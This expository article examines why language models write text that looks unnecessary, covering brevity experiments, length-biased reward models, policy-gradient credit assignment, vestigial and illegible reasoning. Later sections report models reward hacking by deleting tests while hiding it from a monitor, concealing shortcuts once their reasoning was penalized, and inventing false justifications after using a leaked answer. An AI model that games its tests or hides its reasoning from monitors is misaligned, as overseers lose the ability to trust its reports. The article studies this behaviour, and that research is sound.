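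Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested which features of those thoughts mattered. They used AlfWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as putting a spray bottle on a toilet. In one version of the solved examples, they moved all the thoughts to the beginning. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase with no information about the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

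| Model | Thoughts between actions | Thoughts at the beginning | Placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's success. The GPT models' results support this fairly well. But Claude Opus, the best model with the original examples, completed 34 of 60 tasks with them and only 18 when placebos replaced the thoughts. The experiment changed only the examples in the prompt, and the models could still write their own thoughts, so the results don't show what happens when an agent writes none.

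How closely the examples matched the task mattered more. When both examples showed a different kind of household task, no model completed more than 7% of its tasks. Some of the apparent benefit of written thoughts may therefore come from having a close example to copy.

Asking for more text can also cause problems. In its guide to Codex, a family of models for coding agents, OpenAI tells developers to remove any request for an initial plan, preambles or status updates, because such requests can make the model stop before it has finished the job. OpenAI gives no figures. The problem resembles the one with missing message labels. A message to the user often comes at the end of a job, so a model that has just written one may be more likely to stop. OpenAI's own Codex prompt tells the model to record its plans with a separate tool instead of sending them to the user as messages.

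Before GPT-5.3-Codex, the system generated progress updates by itself, and OpenAI's guide advised against prompting for them because the request could disrupt the model. From that version on, developers can ask for updates and specify their style.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from task difficulty, especially whether a task requires several steps that depend on one another. The strictest prompt in Adeyemi and colleagues' study allowed only the answer, in at most 15 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the four paid models.

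| Model | GSM8K, full sentences | GSM8K, telegraphic | GSM8K, answer only | BoolQ, full sentences | BoolQ, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 95.6 | 57.5 | 87.6 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 69.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 12.7 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 38.5 | 89.7 | 90.9 |

The models didn't need full sentences to solve the word problems, but they did need written steps. On BoolQ, where the passage supplies the facts, they did slightly better with no written reasoning. This counts against Hakim's suggestion that brevity failed to help on BoolQ because models need to elaborate when they combine sentences from a passage. Hakim used only 34 BoolQ problems, all selected because large models did badly on them.

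Hidden reasoning can replace some of the steps missing from the visible answer. GPT-5.4 was the only one of the four paid models that reasoned in a hidden section, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell the least when the prompt asked for the answer alone. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The telegraphic prompt saved little or no money on GPT-5.4, because most of the billed output was hidden reasoning, which the prompt did not shorten.

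The terse prompts for another reasoning model, Kimi-K2.6, came with lower token limits. Its hidden reasoning used up all the available tokens, so it returned a blank response to at least 99% of the questions. Adeyemi and colleagues excluded Kimi-K2.6 from their averages, but a developer who asks for brevity and sets a low token limit could run into the same problem.

JetBrains found no clear loss in performance from terse commentary in an agent on a low reasoning setting, though its test could have missed a moderate loss. Anthropic found a drop in models that can reason at length before they act. This is surprising because hidden reasoning can replace visible notes, so we would expect terse commentary to hurt most when an agent reasons little. Anthropic's tasks may have been so hard that the notes still helped, or the hidden reasoning itself may have changed.

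Models also respond differently depending on their training. The same 200-word instruction from Alyosify and colleagues shortened Mistral-7B's output by 17.5% and Qwen2.5-3B's by 68.4%. A model trained to explain its work as it goes may depend on those explanations more than one trained to work silently. Anthropic believes Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems, but has not published figures or said whether it means visible text or hidden reasoning. The less verbose Opus 4.6 had the same 3% drop, so a habit specific to Opus 4.7 probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

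## Why models write text that looks unnecessary

A model learns its style in several stages of training, and each stage could leave it writing things that readers don't need. It first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then fine-tune it on sample conversations, train it to write responses that human or automated raters prefer, and, if it is a reasoning model, reward it for reaching correct answers. The calendar agent could have learned to write "Happy to help with this!" at one stage, its progress notes at another and "wait" at a third.

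### Habits copied from people

People greet one another, announce what they are about to do and sum up at the end, so a model trained to predict their text will do these things too. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) examines the effect of training data by comparing small models that answer questions about images, each trained on two different collections. The four-billion-parameter model trained on DatologyAI's own selection of data needed 0.41 trillion arithmetic operations per correct answer. The same model trained on the original collection needed 0.96 trillion and was 14.2 percentage points less accurate. Both used the same amount of computation per token, so these figures imply that the second model's answers were nearly twice as long.

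Another model of the same size, Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 1,284 tokens per answer, compared with about 30 for DatologyAI's model, but was only about one point more accurate. DatologyAI's business is curating data, and it selected for correct answers as well as short ones, so brevity alone did not produce the gain in accuracy. Still, the comparison shows that a model can be wordy because its training examples were wordy.

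Text that looks like a model's own invention can be a copy. *The unintelligibility is ours* describes DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model began in complete sentences, but later dropped verbs, left out the spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names. This shorthand can take more tokens than full words, even though it looks like a way to save them, since DeepSeek had penalized long reasoning during training. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while the model's abbreviations "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, and would have taken 89 with the words written out.

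The model also occasionally switched to Chinese, and sometimes misspelled it. In one case it wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters both sound like *dào*, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily choose the wrong one. The model doesn't type, so it must have learned the mistake from text that people typed. It is hard to see how a search for efficient notation would produce such an error, though these are single passages and not a measurement.

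### Raters who prefer longer answers

After the first stage, developers often train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. They show raters pairs of replies and fit the reward model's scores r to the raters' choices, usually with this formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose two replies are identical except that one ends with a recap, and raters choose the one with the recap 55% of the time (an invented figure). The formula then gives the recap a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A single rater wouldn't notice such a slight preference, but the chatbot's training applies the bonus to every reply, including those where a recap helps nobody.

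According to DatologyAI's summary, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that chatbots gained from training on human preferences. Some of that improvement may have been illusory, because language models that judge replies also score long ones higher. When Dubois and colleagues (2024) corrected AlpacaEval, an automatic contest between chatbots, for the length of replies, its agreement with a ranking based on people's votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained on preferences lost the most from the correction.

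This research is about ordinary chat. Developers have also known of the problem for years, so current reward models may be less biased toward length. A preference for length explains recaps and restatements well, since they are an easy way to add length, but it doesn't explain "wait" in a hidden section that raters never saw.

### Notes written for the user

Of the kinds of text that look unnecessary, commentary between tool calls has the best-documented origin. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to give a plan at the start and progress updates as it works. The updates are for people watching the agent, and OpenAI considers them more useful on longer jobs.

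OpenAI's sample output shows that such a note can be only loosely related to the work. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco. After some hidden reasoning, the model says it will check a live service and give the temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, but it requests only Fahrenheit in the tool call that follows. This is not an error, because the model can convert the number later, but the note evidently did not specify what the call would request.

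### How training credits every token

Hidden reasoning is shaped by a different process, reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes this as, in effect, a search for the chain of thought that is most useful for getting a high reward. On that view, text survives in the reasoning because it helps. This is surely partly true, since written reasoning greatly raises accuracy on hard problems. But the software scores the whole attempt and cannot directly identify which words helped.

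In the simplest version, called a policy gradient, the update after one attempt is:

change in weights = η × (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward of several attempts at the same task, and η sets the size of the step. π is the probability the model gave each token yₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. R − b is the same for every token in an attempt, so if the reward is above the baseline, the update raises the probability of every token, whether or not it was useful.

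Suppose the calendar agent attempts its repair four times. Each time, it either opens with "Happy to help with this!" or skips it, then blames either the leap-year rule or the time zone. Each option starts with a 50% probability. Only blaming the leap-year rule leads to a passing test, which earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.5.

| Attempt | Opener | Diagnosis | Reward | R − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
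| 1 | Yes | Leap year | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Time zone | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | Leap year | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | No | Time zone | 0 | −0.5 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a separate weight sets the log-odds of each choice and η is 1. Each attempt moves both weights by 0.25, toward the choices it contains if it succeeded and away from them if it failed. All four attempts raise the log-odds of the leap-year diagnosis, for a total increase of 1, so its probability goes from 50% to 73%. For the opener, attempts 1 and 3 add 0.25 each, attempt 2 subtracts 0.25, and attempt 4 adds 0.25 because it failed without an opener. The opener's probability rises to 62%, although the opener had no effect on whether the attempts succeeded.

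In another batch, luck might count against the opener. Over many batches these chance effects cancel, because training changes a token's probability, on average, in proportion to its advantage, which Du and colleagues measured by resampling. An opener that never affects the outcome has an advantage of zero, so this kind of training doesn't systematically favor useless text or remove it.

That lets useless text become more or less common by chance, and the change can be hard to reverse. If the opener happens to reach 99% of attempts, those without it become so rare that later batches seldom contain both kinds to compare. In a real model, the same weights also affect many choices, so an update that strengthens good reasoning may strengthen a useless verbal habit that depends on the same internal features. Many training methods also penalize a model for moving far from its earlier version, which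 preserves old habits, useful or not. A reader of *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) compared this to a program trained with such a method to land a simulated spacecraft. After landing, the program keeps firing the rockets at random because it began by acting at random.

### Vestigial reasoning

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Caleb Biddulph proposed that much of the text in reasoning sections is a leftover of this kind, like a vestigial organ in an animal. The text was correlated with reward at some point in training, and nothing has removed it since. It may even be accurate. For example, a model might first learn to write down the reason for a decision and later learn to make the decision in a single forward pass. It may still write down the correct reason, even though doing so no longer helps it decide.

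The main evidence comes from a small experiment on loan applications. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter chat model to follow a secret rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to follow the rule, but its reasoning rarely mentioned nationality and discussed other parts of the application instead.

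Biddulph predicted that the trained model would decide in much the same way without the reasoning, and Arditi tested this by forcing it to give its recommendation immediately. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time with its reasoning and 73.6% of the time without it, or 81.3% if the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation. The improvement from changing the prompt gives that explanation some support. But if half of the applications deserved approval, guessing would score 50%, and the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing, so some of the text may have helped. Biddulph mentions, for instance, that the model could have put some indirect sign of nationality into its reasoning and read it back. The task is also very easy, so the result is weak evidence about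 problems that need several steps.

The loan experiment also shows that the outcome of training can depend on where it starts. Training made the model mention an attribute more often if mentioning it had coincided with correct decisions before training, and less often if it had coincided with wrong ones. For example, if the secret rule is to approve applicants with a *negative* net income, a model that brings up income will probably argue for the sensible decision, which is wrong here. It does better when it discusses something else, such as the applicant's master's degree, so training favored attempts that mentioned the degree. Talking about the degree was useful at that stage only because it kept the model off the subject of income.

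Vestigial reasoning would also explain some of the decorative steps that Zhao and colleagues found in mathematical solutions. One reader objected that vestigial reasoning should mostly disappear if developers penalize length, because the penalty gives every useless token a slightly negative advantage and the policy gradient then makes such tokens less likely. The reader pointed out that DeepSeek-R1 had no such penalty and reasons at excessive length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* confirms that the model keeps returning to versions of a problem it has already explored.

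Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably work, but advised against it because it would also reward models for compressing their reasoning into forms people can't read. In the loan task, Biddulph expected that a penalty would eventually lead the model to write no reasoning at all. DeepSeek V3.2 had a penalty on length, and it responded at least partly by writing in a shorthand that looks short. This suggests that penalties have less precise effects than the participants in this exchange assumed.

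### Odd words, mixed languages and gibberish

Reasoning sections sometimes contain text that no reader could use. The best-known examples come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, which wrote strings like "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions" in the middle of otherwise intelligible reasoning. According to The Decoder, the study that published these strings found the odd vocabulary consistent but opaque. Readers of METR's evaluation of GPT-5 noticed long rows of dots in its reasoning, nearly always in blocks of 16. Other models switch languages. In a test by Apollo Research, 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, and the foreign words often made sense in context.

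1a3orn lists six explanations for strange text, and several could be true at once. They imply different results if someone removes or discourages the text.

| Explanation | Why the text appears | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | The new usage is more efficient for the model | Removing it hurts a lot |
| By-products | Training credited it by accident | Removing it hurts little or not at all |
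| A fresh start | Nonsense breaks up a repetitive line of thought | Removing it hurts somewhat, and it comes in long blocks |
| Concealment | The model is hiding its reasoning from people | More of it when people are likely to be checking |
| Drift | Nothing holds the model to ordinary language | Training it away costs nothing |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere | It appears mostly on unusual questions |

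The evidence so far counts against the idea that models write this text to hide something. The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary text, but 6,943 times as common in tests of the model's intentions, where hiding something would have been more useful.

The most direct evidence for by-products is a remark in Meta's report on a coding model, which a reader quoted to 1a3orn. Meta's researchers observed that gibberish usually earned lower rewards and declined early in training, but could increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially in software engineering tasks. The four attempts in the table would lead us to expect this. Long agent tasks take a lot of compute, so training may include fewer attempts, which would give accidents less chance to cancel out, though Meta didn't give a cause in its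 remark.

DeepSeek's experience with R1 is evidence against drift as the only cause. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. It reported that this caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance". 1a3orn notes that if mixing languages were only drift, preventing it should not hurt performance. Mixing languages may therefore have been somewhat useful to the model. But the drop could also have come from training the model toward two goals at once, since an extra reward for almost any feature of style might slightly reduce accuracy.

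In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose had models answer from only the legible parts of their reasoning. They did worse, which suggested that the illegible parts were of some use to them. But when Jose sampled 100 solutions to each of 100 questions, legibility did not correlate with accuracy overall, though it correlated positively on some questions and negatively on others.

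Some of the gibberish most likely appeared because the company running the model had set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's experiment with DeepSeek-R1 on graduate-level science questions and changed only the company whose servers ran the model. The average illegibility score, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no solution was seriously hard to read. The model also answered more questions correctly, 40.5% instead of 36.6%. On the questions where the first company's output had been least legible, the model was wrong 78% of the time on that company's servers and 48% of the time on the new ones, though selecting questions by their illegibility in the first run exaggerates this gap.

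Jose accepted this and wrote that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Jose still thinks the models got some use from the illegible text, and points out that such text can be worse than a clear argument but better than nothing. nostalgebraist agreed that comparing illegible text with a clear argument is separate from comparing it with no text, and had tested only the first. Resampling a sentence and deleting it differ in the same way. Even a clean version of Jose's test would leave the model with unusual text to read, as other deletions do.

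OpenAI runs o3 itself, so a faulty server doesn't explain the model's endless repetitions. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers who published o3's reasoning, has since reported that the repetitions seem to come almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after the model had learned to solve problems. Before that stage, o3's vocabulary had already drifted far from ordinary English, but the repetitions were mostly absent. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Schoen and nostalgebraist both say they think the repetitions don't help the model, but they disagree about the drift in vocabulary. Schoen expects it from any model that developers reward only for correct answers, and suspects that companies with more readable models have trained the reasoning text directly. But nostalgebraist thinks o3 looks like an exception, because models from many other developers stay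 close to plain English.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

If useless text comes from training, a developer can try to train it away, but an accident at Google shows that this may change a model's words much more than its behavior. In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google penalized a model for reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. By mistake, Google also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that during training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

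If the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start, and the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, it would have mentioned 89 of 100 at the start and 80 of 126 at the end. The number of silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth. The vocabulary fell by much more, 61%, so the model probably also came to mention its shortcuts more briefly or in milder words. Someone counting only the words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

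As a rough control, Google did a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. The model in that run mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions when it was computed with the reasoning. The penalty may not have caused the extra hacking, because models often discover more shortcuts as training goes on.

Biddulph had discussed a similar case, in which OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat at by deleting the tests. When the reward depended only on the tests, the model said briefly that it would delete them and did so. When a monitor also penalized any mention of cheating, the model wrote a long and apparently sincere attempt at the problem, then deleted the tests with barely a hint that it would. Biddulph speculates that the long attempt was left over from early in training,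 when the model still tried to solve the problems, and that the model escaped the penalty when it gave up without saying so. If so, penalizing mentions of cheating preserved a lot of other text that had no use.

Such accidents don't always have a visible effect. OpenAI found that it too had sometimes graded its models' reasoning by mistake. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear evidence that this made the reasoning less informative to people who monitor it, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, found the evidence largely but not completely reassuring. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier experiments also disagreed with each other. The strength of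 the pressure probably matters, as does whether the behavior behind the words is rewarded. Google's model still earned rewards from its shortcuts, so training still favored taking them without mentioning them. A polite opener has no such behavior behind it, but an agent that learns not to write a diagnosis such as "the parser ignores leap years" may still work from that diagnosis where nobody can read it.

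### Why the origin doesn't settle the function

Knowing where a habit came from does not tell a developer whether the model uses it now. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write progress notes for people, but once the notes are in the input, a later edit can depend on them. A step that once helped the model can also become unnecessary after further training. Strange text could go through several such changes. 1a3orn imagines a repeated word that starts as an accident, then helps the model get unstuck, and eventually takes on a meaning. Jose suggests that meaningless tokens may help just by giving the model more forward passes, as filler does.

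Asking the model is a poor way to find out. If a user asks the calendar agent why it says "Happy to help with this!", it will probably answer that it wants to be friendly. It generates that answer like any other text, with no record of the training updates that made the phrase likely. Models are unreliable even about decisions they have just made. The loan model seldom named the rule it was following, and Biddulph cites research by Anthropic in which a model used a test answer leaked in its input, then made up a different justification.

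Researchers could learn more by comparing a model before and after each stage of training, as Kou and colleagues did for "wait" in OLMo-3. If the recaps appear only after training on human preferences, the raters are probably the cause. This comparison requires the intermediate versions, which most companies don't release. They also withhold the training data and, as Ronacher complains, usually the raw reasoning. The arguments about o3 therefore rely on excerpts that other people chose and on guesses about what each company did to its models before release.
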